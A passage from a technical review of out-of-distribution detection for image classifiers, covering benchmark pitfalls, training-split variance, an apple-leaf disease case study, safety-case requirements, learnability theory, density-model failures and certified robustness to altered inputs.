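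Zhang and colleagues count every such alarm as a mistake, but many of these alarms would prevent a wrong label, since the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.4% when the shifted images were included. The fall in AUROC therefore shows that detectors confuse the two kinds of shift, but it overstates the harm to a user who mainly wants to avoid wrong labels.

Networks pretrained on much larger datasets did better in some of these tests. Zhang and colleagues compared three networks with the same transformer architecture. DINOv2, with a classification layer trained on ImageNet, outperformed the ordinary ImageNet network on near-OOD and far-OOD inputs, whether or not the test included shifted images. CLIP, used without further training, was better at far-OOD detection, but its near-OOD results were mixed. Part of the improvement may come from seeing the test classes during pretraining,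 as with ImageNet-21k.

### Useful and irrelevant features

A low AUROC can mean that the features do not distinguish OOD inputs from ID ones, or that they do but the detection score does not use the difference. Li and colleagues separated these causes by training a linear classifier to tell ID features from OOD features for each combination of four ImageNet networks and three OOD datasets. A real detector could not be trained this way because it has no examples of future OOD inputs.

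On the harder datasets, even this classifier could not separate the two groups clearly. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features. This claim is a little too strong, since a non-linear classifier might find a difference that a linear one misses. But no ordinary detector can be expected to find that difference without examples.

They also reduced the features used by the Mahalanobis score to between 32 and 256 main directions of variation, choosing the number that worked best for each OOD dataset. The score would not have this help in practice. It raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average, so irrelevant features had been obscuring useful information in the ordinary score.

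A calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the features are independent, each with a variance of 1, and that OOD inputs differ from ID inputs only by a shift of 4 in one feature. Using that feature alone, the Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of about 0.995. With $d$ features, the squared distance of an ID input has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2d}$$

The shift adds 16 to the average squared distance. With 512 features, its standard deviation is 32, so random variation in the other 511 features hides most of the difference, and the AUROC drops to about 0.64.

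Which directions are useful depends on the OOD inputs, so an engineer cannot just keep a fixed set. In one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped detect new object classes worsened detection of textures, plants and animals. This is one reason a detector can perform best on one test set and poorly on another.

### Known classes among the OOD images

Uncleaned OOD test sets can contain many images of in-distribution (ID) classes. According to *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), Bitterwolf and colleagues found that more than half of the images in some widely used OOD test sets for ImageNet contained objects from ID classes. They built the NINCO test set to avoid this problem.

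The effect is easy to estimate. Suppose a share $q$ of the OOD images actually belong to known classes and receive the same scores as other ID images. If the detector's AUROC on the true OOD images is $A$, the test will give

$$(1-q)\,A + 0.5\,q$$

With $q = 0.5$, a perfect detector has a measured AUROC of 75% and a measured FPR95 of 47.5%. The error also distorts comparisons, because it penalises detectors for recognising known objects well.

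Balachandran found a different mistake in a test on scanned documents, where memos were labelled OOD even though the model had been trained on them. The detector being tested switches off parts of a language model's attention mechanism and measures how the model's output features change. Its AUROC with memos as the OOD class was 0.326, far below chance. The detector had used the training memos to learn what familiar documents look like, so it correctly treated new memos as familiar and ranked them as more typical than most of the other documents.

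Balachandran removed the memos and trained the model again. The figures are average AUROCs over five runs:

| Detector | Memos used in training | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-based detector | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Linear classifier trained on both groups | 1.000 | 0.985 |

The correction rescued the detector from an apparent disaster, but it also showed that the much simpler Mahalanobis score works slightly better.

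The last row suggests a way to find such mistakes without retraining the model. A linear classifier trained with the labels can easily separate a class the network has learned, while ordinary detectors classify it as in-distribution. Balachandran therefore suspects a leak if the linear classifier has an AUROC close to 1 and the best ordinary detector has one below 0.65. In tests with deliberately leaked classes from CIFAR, this rule caught 18 of 20 leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. The 52 cases come from only four trained networks, so they are not fully independent.

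The rule flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD datasets, the pair with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD. Balachandran attributes this to the difficulty of that pair. The preprint has a single author and needs independent confirmation, but nothing in it suggests that the leak affects the standard benchmarks. The leak is a greater risk when an engineer builds a new test by relabelling one of the system's existing classes as unknown.

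### Changes in appearance mistaken for new classes

A test can also be too easy if a detector can pass it by recognising a different image style. Li and colleagues report that the ImageNet-OOD team criticised earlier benchmarks for mixing semantic and covariate shift in this way.

Small processing details can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues excluded two popular test sets from OpenOOD because resizing had left visible artefacts that made the images trivial to detect. In each benchmark, they also included at least one near-OOD dataset from the same source as the ID data, such as CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10.

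### Rankings that change with the split

Even a clean test can give a different winner when someone trains the same network again. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, varied which images went into the training set and which into the test set. They compared seven detection scores on each resulting network. The following results are for a small network called MobileNet, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and house numbers as the OOD data. The threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs:

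| Score | OOD inputs detected, average | Difference between best and worst split | Lowest and highest rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 41.3% | 61.8 points | 7th to 1st |
| Largest logit | 40.7% | 61.5 points | 5th to 1st |
| MSP | 35.9% | 54.6 points | 7th to 3rd |
| Mahalanobis | 22.9% | 41.9 points | 6th to 1st |
| Nearest neighbours | 11.2% | 20.4 points | 7th to 4th |

The energy score came first on one split and last on another. Accuracy did not predict this, since it averaged 75.0% with a standard deviation of half a point. Networks with nearly equal accuracy can therefore respond very differently to unfamiliar inputs, as one would expect if the training loss does not constrain that response.

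Most of the uncertainty in the detection rate comes from training, so testing on more OOD images would not remove it. When Szyc and colleagues kept one network and drew different samples of house-number images, the share that the energy score detected varied by only two percentage points. An error bar based on the number of test images would therefore be far too narrow.

Some comparisons were much more stable. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 objects as the OOD inputs, the energy score ranked first or second on every split, and its detection rate varied by 2.5 points. The number of training runs an engineer needs therefore depends on the network and the OOD inputs. OpenOOD uses three runs on its smaller benchmarks but only one network per method on ImageNet. ASH's lead over ReAct on ImageNet is less than a point for near-OOD inputs and could easily disappear with another network.

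### A test on apple leaves

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) tested several methods on a practical problem, diagnosing diseases in apple orchards. The ID data were 15,675 outdoor photographs of leaves in five classes: healthy leaves and four diseases. All methods used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The OOD test images were cars, textures and flowers. The methods that needed outliers for training used 1,600 other images of varied objects.

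The first three columns of figures are AUROCs. Accuracy is an average over the five classes, so that rare diseases count as much as common ones:

| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers | FPR95 on flowers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% | 100% | 93.4% |
| Energy score | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% | 99.6% | 93.4% |
| Separate class outputs | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% | 74.5% | 94.2% |
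| Outlier exposure | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% | 84.7% | 93.6% |
| Energy margins | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 21.2% | 92.3% |
| Extra class for outliers | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 94.4% |

The ordinary classifier diagnosed leaves well, but at the usual threshold it accepted every flower as in-distribution. The paper reports the MSP's AUROC on flowers as 58% in its text and 41.5% in its table, and both figures are poor. For most methods, cars were about as hard to detect as flowers, although a person would find a car much easier than a flower to distinguish from an apple leaf.

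The original network's features were more useful for detection than its MSP. When Shah measured the distance from each flower to its five nearest training images in that network's feature space, the AUROC was 81%. Replacing the MSP with the energy score made almost no difference. Fine-tuning with energy margins raised the nearest-neighbour AUROC to 98%, so it improved the features as well as the score.

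Separate class outputs helped without any outliers. This version replaces the softmax with an independent probability for each class:

$$p_c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f_c(x)}}$$

Independent probabilities need not sum to one, so all of them can be low. For a picture with logits (−3, −4, −5), softmax gives a top probability of 0.67, while the independent probabilities are all below 0.05. Low independent probabilities can therefore indicate that a picture belongs to none of the classes, although ordinary training does not require low logits for a picture outside them, such as a flower.

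The extra class did far better than outlier exposure on apple leaves, probably more because of how the network was trained than because of the extra class itself. Both methods used the same 1,600 images, marked as outliers, so the extra class did not have better data, although Shah treats it as an upper bound because it requires labelled outliers from the start. Shah trained the network with the extra class starting from its ImageNet weights, using independent outputs, but applied outlier exposure to a finished classifier at a low learning rate, because training with it from the start was unstable. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained both methods the same way, the results were almost equal.

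Shah also tried the constrained optimisation that learns from an unlabelled stream of inputs. In early attempts, the penalty for breaking the constraints grew until it dominated training, and accuracy fell by 20%. Shah had to cap the penalty and let the detector flag 10% of the leaves instead of 5%. The final AUROCs were between 76% and 87%, with an accuracy of 91.6%. A method that needs this much adjustment may be hard to use without OOD images to test it on.

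The near-perfect result for the extra class is limited evidence that the method would work in an orchard. Both the outliers and the test images were mostly pictures of things other than leaves, so the network could succeed by learning what a leaf looks like. In an orchard, OOD inputs are more likely to be leaves with a disease outside the five classes or with two diseases. The original dataset included rare conditions and leaves with several diseases, but Shah removed them to simplify the task. Using the rare conditions as OOD inputs would have made a harder and more relevant test. Shah also reports only one result per method, so it is unclear how much another training run would change it.

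### What a safety engineer has to show

If a detector in a car or robot misses an OOD input, someone could be injured. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review how detectors could contribute to a safety case, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They found many proposed detectors for driving and robotics but only limited work on verifying them in safety-critical settings.

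The argument starts with the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system should work. For a car, it might specify types of road, the heaviest rain and the range of speeds. The domain differs from the training distribution. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign recogniser for European roads, whose domain excludes Chinese signs but includes rare European ones. The training data may contain too few examples of those rare signs, and the network may also fail to learn a sign that the data cover well.

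The engineer should respond differently to each problem. The car can refuse to operate where Chinese signs are in use, but it has to cope with rare European signs, so the engineer needs to collect more examples of them. If the network has failed to learn a sign, the engineer needs to change the training. An OOD detector may miss this case because the sign is common in the training data.

Hodge and colleagues recommend writing measurable requirements for the detector before building it, such as a maximum error rate at a stated threshold, because a requirement like "a robust OOD detector" is too vague to test. Someone independent of the developers should then check the finished model, including near the limits of its domain. For the car, foreseeable OOD inputs might include foreign signs, damaged signs and advertisements that resemble signs. Testing on photographs of flowers instead would be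 a poor substitute, even if the detector achieved an excellent AUROC on them.

The required error rate should follow from the harm that an error can cause. Suppose a warehouse robot meets an unfamiliar obstacle ten times a month, and one missed obstacle in 50 leads to a collision. If the detector misses a share $m$ of the obstacles, the expected number of collisions per month is

$$10 \cdot m \cdot \tfrac{1}{50} = 0.2\,m$$

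If the operator will tolerate one collision in ten years, or 120 months, $m$ must be at most 4.2%. A detector that missed 21% of obstacles, which was the energy-margin method's miss rate on flowers, would lead to a collision about every two years. To show with 95% confidence that $m$ is no higher than 4.2%, a tester would need 71 independent trials without a miss. Those trials must also resemble the obstacles the robot will meet, which is harder to establish than the number of trials.

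A detector that misses few OOD inputs can raise too many false alarms. If a robot's camera takes ten pictures a second and the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary pictures, the detector will raise about 1,800 false alarms an hour. The robot would hardly move, and its operators would soon ignore the warnings. Hodge and colleagues say that in safety-critical uses, missing few OOD inputs matters more than a high AUROC, but they warn that false alarms slow a system down and make operators distrust it. One remedy is to require several alarms in a row, although the robot then reacts later.

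A detector should also ignore changes that do not affect the task. Hodge and colleagues describe a ground robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A detector might flag a building with black ceilings, even though the robot could drive safely there. Familiar inputs can also be dangerous, so counting OOD inputs does not show how many hazards there are.

An alarm is useful only if the system can respond safely. It might slow down, hand control to a person or switch to a simpler controller whose behaviour engineers can verify. Stopping may be safe in a warehouse but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway, and a human driver needs time to understand what is happening before taking over.

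A detector must finish early enough for the system to respond. Zhang and colleagues found that some scores, such as MSP and ReAct, add almost nothing to a network's running time, while others take orders of magnitude longer. Hodge and colleagues report that very few papers give running times and even fewer give the worst case, which is the figure an engineer needs for a moving vehicle.

A detector that uses the classifier's own features can also fail when the classifier does, as in the earlier example of dogs and cats. A separate model can provide a more independent check, but it requires extra computation. It still needs its own tests, because two models trained on the same data can fail on the same inputs.

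The evidence can become outdated after deployment. Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring both single inputs and gradual trends, because a robot's surroundings can change at once, as when lighting fails, or over weeks, as when crops grow. If the domain has changed, the engineer may have to retrain the classifier and the detector. The new network can have the same accuracy as the old one but a very different miss rate, as happened with different training splits, so the engineer needs to measure the miss rate again before relying on the old threshold.

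## What no detector can guarantee

Every miss rate given so far applies only to a particular set of OOD inputs. Without assumptions about the OOD inputs, no detector can guarantee a miss rate for whatever arrives. Some of these assumptions are plausible in practice, but ID data alone cannot confirm them.

### Every detector has blind spots

Suppose a detector accepts a region $A$ that contains 95% of ID inputs. If an OOD distribution produces only inputs inside $A$, the detector flags none of them, so its FPR95 on that distribution is 100%. Such a distribution exists for any detector that accepts some inputs.

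In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove a related result for a detector that uses the exact ID distribution to give each input a single score. If many different inputs share a score, there is always some OOD distribution that the detector separates from ID inputs no better than guessing, whatever the threshold.

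Four pictures are enough to show why:

| Picture | Score | Share of ID inputs | Share of OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 30% | 60% |
| B | 2 | 30% | 0% |
| C | 1 | 20% | 40% |
| D | 1 | 20% | 0% |

In both distributions, 60% of inputs score 2 and 40% score 1. Any threshold therefore accepts the same share of each, and the AUROC is 0.5.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath give a continuous example in which ID inputs are pairs of numbers from a round Gaussian cloud, whose density depends only on distance from the centre. If every point moves onto one diagonal line without changing that distance, the new distribution looks different on a plot, but a detector that scores inputs by this density cannot tell the two distributions apart.

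*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to show that two different OOD distributions can also produce identical scores. In the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, standard detectors separated most kinds of OOD input from ID inputs well, but their scores were poor at distinguishing one kind of OOD input from another. The paper's method records several statistics while a diffusion model removes noise from the input, which can help an operator decide whether to clean up an image, discard it or retrain the classifier. However, the system must accept some region of inputs, so some OOD distribution will always pass.

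These results are less alarming than they first appear. The OOD distribution in the table produces only pictures A and C, both familiar, so the classifier may label them correctly. OpenOOD v1.5 would not count that distribution as OOD, because its definition requires inputs that the ID distribution practically never produces. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath conclude that researchers must specify which OOD distributions matter. If those distributions never overlap with the ID distribution, a detector that accepts exactly the possible ID inputs makes no errors. The remaining difficulty is to learn that set of inputs from a finite number of examples.

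### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study this problem with the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which asks whether a training algorithm comes close to the best possible rule as its data grow. Let $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ and $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ be the average losses of a rule $h$ on ID and OOD inputs. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs is OOD, the overall loss is

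$$R^\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

The algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ sees only a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled ID examples. Detection is learnable for a collection of possible ID and OOD distributions if some algorithm satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R^\alpha(\mathcal{A}(S)) - \inf_h R^\alpha(h)\Big] \le \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n) \to 0$$

for every pair of distributions in the collection and every $\alpha$ from 0 up to 1. The infimum is the lowest loss that any available rule can reach. One bound $\varepsilon(n)$ has to work for all the pairs, including those with OOD distributions that nobody foresaw.

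Learnability requires that a single rule can be almost as good on ID inputs as the best rule for ID inputs, and almost as good on OOD inputs as the best rule for those. Fang and colleagues write this condition as

$$\inf_h R^\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

When the in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs overlap, a single rule may not be able to match the lowest error achievable on each separately. Suppose there is one known class, and 80% of ID inputs are picture A and 20% are picture B, while half of the OOD inputs are B and half are C. Accepting everything gives no errors on ID inputs, and rejecting everything gives none on OOD inputs. But any rule must either accept or reject B. If $\alpha$ is the fraction of inputs that are OOD, accepting B gives an error rate of $0.5\alpha$, and rejecting it gives $0.2(1-\alpha)$.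 If 10% of inputs are OOD, accepting B is better, at 5% against 18%. If half are OOD, rejecting it is better, at 10% against 25%. The training data contain no information about $\alpha$ or the OOD distribution, so the algorithm cannot determine which choice is better.

Fang and colleagues therefore prove that detection is not learnable if every pair of distributions is possible, unless the available rules are trivial. They prove a second impossibility result that holds even if the two distributions do not overlap. It applies to rules of limited flexibility, such as those a network of fixed size can represent, under mild conditions on which inputs the rules can accept and reject. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) reaches similar conclusions in a theory designed to fit the usual evaluation metrics.

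According to *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025), more flexible rules do not help either. To see roughly why, suppose that ID inputs can be any number between 0 and 1 except a single number, and that every OOD input is that missing number. No finite sample of ID inputs can show which number is missing. A detector that accepts nearly all numbers may accept the missing one and so miss every OOD input, while a detector that accepts only the numbers in its training sample will reject almost all new ID inputs.

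Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for all non-overlapping pairs. With $\alpha = 0.1$, that limit is 9%, compared with a 10% error for a system that has no detector and accepts everything. They also disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection would be learnable if the available rules had limited flexibility and included a perfect one.

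### Assumptions that make detection learnable

For ordinary fully connected networks and non-overlapping distributions, Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable with some network architecture if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images. An algorithm could in principle memorise every ID image and reject the rest. But if there were $M$ equally likely ID images, it would need about $3M$ random examples to cover 95% of them, so this guarantee has no practical value when $M$ is huge.

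A useful guarantee needs an assumption about how ID and OOD inputs are arranged. Garov and Chaudhuri compare several, and distinguish between two kinds of guarantee. In uniform learning, one can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. In non-uniform learning, the algorithm eventually stops with a sufficiently good detector, but nobody can give a limit in advance. All rows of the table assume that the distributions do not overlap:

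| Further assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | impossible | impossible |
| A gap of known size between ID and OOD inputs | possible | possible if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| A known limit on how fast the ID or OOD density changes | possible | possible if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| A convex ID region (two or more dimensions) | impossible | impossible |
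| A convex ID region and an ID distribution with a density | possible | impossible |

If there is a gap between ID and OOD inputs, so that no OOD input lies within a distance $\tau$ of any ID input, a simple detector can accept everything within $\tau$ of a training example and reject everything else. It never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer ID inputs as the training set grows. This is the nearest-neighbour score with $k=1$ and a threshold of $\tau$. Fang and colleagues also find that, with such a gap, Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector approaches the best possible rule, provided the input space is bounded and closed and the ID classes are learnable.

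The number of training examples needed can still be enormous. If ID inputs fill a ball of radius $5\tau$ in $d$ dimensions, covering it takes at least $5^d$ balls of radius $\tau$, each centred on a training example. That is at least 25 examples in two dimensions and about 95 trillion in twenty. Real data may need far fewer if they vary in only a few directions.

A gap between ID and far-OOD inputs is plausible, but it has to exist in the space where the detector measures distance. In the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, dogs had almost the same features as cats, so there was no useful gap between them. The gap also depends on the OOD inputs, so no amount of ID data can confirm it.

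The density assumption does not require a gap between ID and OOD inputs, so it can cover some near-OOD inputs. If the OOD density is zero at every ID input and can rise only gradually, very few OOD inputs can lie close to an ID input. A detector can therefore make few mistakes by accepting inputs within small balls around the training examples. Fang and colleagues left open when near-OOD detection is feasible. This gives one answer, but only for someone who knows how gradually the OOD density changes.

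### Density models

A density model is trained to estimate how probable an input is under the ID distribution, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$. Flagging low-density inputs appears to address the problem directly, since the model requires no class labels.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that such models can rank inputs the wrong way round. They used Glow, a network whose densities one can calculate exactly. Their results are in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of values in the image, so lower figures mean a higher density:

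| Training data | New images from the same dataset | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | House numbers: 2.389 |
| Photographs of clothing | 2.958 | Handwritten digits: 1.833 |

The difference of 1.075 bits per value in the first row adds up to about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 values. Two other kinds of density model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, made the same mistake. Glow made it throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. A model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density than house numbers.

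House-number images can get a higher density than ID images partly because they vary less. For example, a Gaussian model might have 3,072 independent values, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its log density is a constant minus half the squared distance from the centre. ID inputs have an average squared distance of 3,072, while OOD inputs with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 have an average of 768. The OOD inputs therefore have a much higher density, even though the model matches the ID distribution exactly.

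In this example, a detector could still separate the groups almost perfectly by flagging inputs that are too close to the centre. Nearly all ID inputs are about 55 from the centre, while the OOD inputs are about 28 from it. The region that contains nearly all samples is called the typical set, and it need not include the points of highest density. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) offers this as a possible explanation of the failures and proposes a new test based on it.

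Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath doubt the explanation because it implies that the true CIFAR-10 distribution could, very rarely, produce a house number, which they consider implausible. They attribute the high densities to errors in the models, and show how small such errors can be. Suppose there are a million equally likely ID images and 10,000 OOD images. A perfect model gives each ID image a probability of $10^{-6}$ and each OOD image zero. If a model wrongly moves 1% of the total probability to the OOD images, each OOD image gets $10^{-6}$, slightly more than the $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$ that each ID image gets.

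That model would generate a correct image 99% of the time, and the average log-probability of ID images would fall by only 0.01. But it would rank every OOD image as more familiar than every ID image, so its AUROC as a detector would be zero even though it generates excellent images.

### The best density model and the best detector

An accurate density model is not necessarily the best detector. Li and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. ID inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The model is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and the same variance, and its density is the detection score. The model fits the ID data best at $\mu = 0$, but detection improves as $\mu$ moves towards minus infinity.

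With $\mu = 0$, inputs near zero rank as most familiar. The AUROC is 0.855, because some ID inputs on the far left look unusual and some OOD inputs fall near zero. With $\mu = -1$, the AUROC rises to 0.919. As $\mu$ goes to minus infinity, the score ranks smaller numbers as more familiar and the AUROC reaches its maximum of 0.921, even though the model then fits the ID data very badly.

The advantage depends on knowing that OOD inputs lie to the right. If their mean were −2 instead, the detector with $\mu$ at minus infinity would have an AUROC of 0.079, while the accurate model would still have 0.855. Someone who did not know the direction would do better with the accurate model.

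Bayes' theorem explains the difference. The odds that an input is OOD are

$$\frac{p(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{p(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

A density model estimates only $p_{\text{in}}$. Ranking inputs by it gives the right order if $p_{\text{out}}$ is the same everywhere, but whether it is depends on how the inputs are measured. If $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1, its density is 1 throughout. Recording $x^2$ instead gives the input 0.1 a density of 5 and the input 0.9 a density of about 0.56. The inputs are the same, but one now appears nine times as probable as the other. The ratio $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ would stay the same, because both densities change by the same factor at each input.

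Experiments with larger models show the same conflict. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the features of each ImageNet class and deliberately made the covariance less accurate. Detection improved steadily as the fit got worse. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath treated a trained Glow model as the true ID distribution, so that they knew its density exactly, and trained a second model on samples from it. With photographs of celebrities as OOD inputs, the true density had an AUROC of 0.96 and the less accurate second model had 0.98.

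### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue more broadly against detectors based on classifiers. They point out that training a classifier doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes the known classes from everything else. A score based on its logits measures uncertainty about the label, and a score based on its features measures distance from the training examples. Neither measures the probability that the input came from another distribution. A detector can therefore flag an ID input that has an uncertain label or unusual features, and miss an OOD input that has a confident label or familiar features. For this reason, Li and colleagues consider the whole approach misspecified and don't expect small changes to the scores to fix it.

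Li and colleagues demonstrate the problem of uncertain in-distribution labels with photographs that show more than one object. ImageNet assigns one label to each photograph, but if a picture contains both a dog and a bicycle, a good classifier may divide its probability between them. The researchers used human annotations to select ImageNet images to which several labels apply. Logit-based scores separated these from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

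The detectors made the opposite error on pictures of striped textures. ImageNet classifiers were as confident on these pictures as on ID images, so the detectors performed close to chance. Across 14 ImageNet models and several test sets, detectors using logit-based scores accepted more than 60% of OOD inputs on average when the threshold was set to accept 95% of ID inputs.

The first two tests use images chosen because the scores fail on them. They show that uncertainty about the label doesn't always match whether an input is OOD, but they don't measure how often this happens in a given application. The average over 14 models is better evidence that the problem is common with ImageNet.

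Combining the two kinds of score does not reliably help. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised MSP, which improved detection of textures for some models but gave no clear advantage on other test sets. Both scores fail when an OOD input has the same features as an ID input.

### Larger models and the remaining error

A larger network trained on more varied images might learn the missing features. To test this, Li and colleagues again trained a linear classifier on real ID and OOD features, this time for twelve models that differed in size and pretraining. The largest was a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data.

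On images of new classes close to ImageNet's, the error was over 5% even with this model's features. The linear classifier misranked more than one in twenty pairs of ID and OOD inputs, despite having trained on examples of both. The error shrank very slowly with scale. The best of six practical detectors always did worse than the linear classifier. Much of the difference disappeared when the Mahalanobis score used only the features most helpful for the particular OOD dataset.

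Balachandran independently measured a similar gap in tests on documents, text and images. In 19 settings without leaked classes, a linear classifier trained with OOD examples had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples closed the gap. For one unseen class, newsgroup posts about Apple hardware, the linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.88, while the detectors had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.60.

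Part of this gap comes from not knowing the OOD distribution, $p_{\text{out}}$, and a different kind of detector would have the same problem. Li and colleagues recommend methods that try to estimate the probability that an input came from another distribution. By Bayes' theorem, that probability depends on $p_{\text{out}}$. ID data contain no information about $p_{\text{out}}$, so even these methods must make assumptions about it.

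### Why imperfect scores can still be useful

A score can rank inputs well without measuring exactly what its user wants to know. In the OpenOOD tests, the best post-hoc detector reached an AUROC of 95.7% on far-OOD inputs for ImageNet, although it used only the activations of a classifier trained on known classes. Li and colleagues accept that such methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. By their argument, this success depends on how label uncertainty or feature distance happens to relate to the OOD inputs, and that relation may differ in another application.

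Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a gap between ID and OOD inputs. The impossibility theorems concern the worst case, so a detector can work well on most of the OOD inputs it receives even if it would fail completely on some distribution.

Pretraining on many classes also reduces the problem, because it encourages a network to learn the differences between similar objects. Li and colleagues agree that extensive pretraining generally improves detection, although it leaves the errors described above.

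Knowing where a system will run can narrow the possible OOD inputs. A camera above a conveyor belt of apples may also record leaves, stones and workers' gloves, but not giraffes. Fang and colleagues studied the case where inputs are bounded and there are only finitely many possible ID distributions. They showed that detection is then learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, a single rule is nearly the best both for the ID inputs and for every OOD distribution that could accompany them. Excluding some OOD distributions makes this condition easier to satisfy.

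For example, suppose foreseen objects make up 90% of the OOD inputs on the belt, and the detector misses 2% of them. If it catches every unforeseen object, it misses 1.8% of all OOD inputs. If it catches none, it misses 11.8%. The operator can therefore treat 11.8% as an upper limit, provided the estimates of 90% and 2% are right. In open-ended settings such as driving, where each unfamiliar object may be of a new kind, an estimate of the share of foreseen objects is much harder to justify.

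### Deliberately altered inputs

Someone may also deliberately alter an OOD input so that the detector accepts it. A detector's average performance on unaltered inputs does not limit how badly it can do on altered ones. For example, when Hein and colleagues altered noise images to raise an ordinary classifier's confidence, the altered images ranked as more familiar than a real CIFAR-10 image in more than 96% of pairs.

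Adversarial training prepares the network for such changes. In outlier exposure, it replaces the loss on each outlier $x'$ with the highest loss among all versions that differ by at most $\epsilon$ in each pixel value:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \log p(c \mid x'+\delta)$$

The network then learns to be unsure about all inputs near an outlier, but only to the extent that the search during training can find the worst ones. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) compares how well several detectors resist small pixel changes. Five adversarially trained methods (GOOD, ACET, CEDA, ROWL and ATOM) resisted them better than the others, and according to the paper, a detector is highly unlikely to resist them without such training. CSI also performed impressively without the auxiliary outliers that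 many of the other detectors relied on.

A failed search for a harmful change does not prove that none exists. Certified methods instead calculate a limit that the score cannot exceed under any permitted change. Suppose that a detector's score is

$$S(x) = 2\max(0, x_1) - \max(0, x_2)$$

and that it accepts inputs with a score of at least 0.5. An outlier at (1, 2) has a score of 0. If each number can change by up to 0.1, the first is at most 1.1 and the second at least 1.9, so the score is at most 2.2 − 1.9 = 0.3. The detector is certain to flag every permitted version. With changes of up to 0.3, the limit is 2.6 − 1.7 = 0.9, and the guarantee is lost.

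The same limits give a guaranteed AUROC, calculated by replacing each OOD score with the highest value it could reach. In the earlier example, ID inputs had scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and OOD inputs had scores of 0.90 and 0.60, for an AUROC of 0.83. If permitted changes can raise the OOD scores to at most 0.97 and 0.65, the ID input still has the higher score in four of the six pairs, so the guaranteed AUROC is 0.67. No method of making those changes can lower the AUROC below that value.

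The guarantee may make the network less accurate, because simple limits become loose in networks with many layers, and training the network to keep them tight restricts what it can learn. For example, if two units both compute $\max(0,x)$ and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero. But for $x$ between 0.9 and 1.1, a calculation that treats the units separately gives only a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

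A developer can protect the accuracy by certifying only a separate discriminator, which estimates $r(x)$, and combining it with an ordinary classifier in the mixture that outlier exposure would ideally learn:

$$p(c \mid x) = r(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(c \mid x) + \frac{1-r(x)}{K}$$

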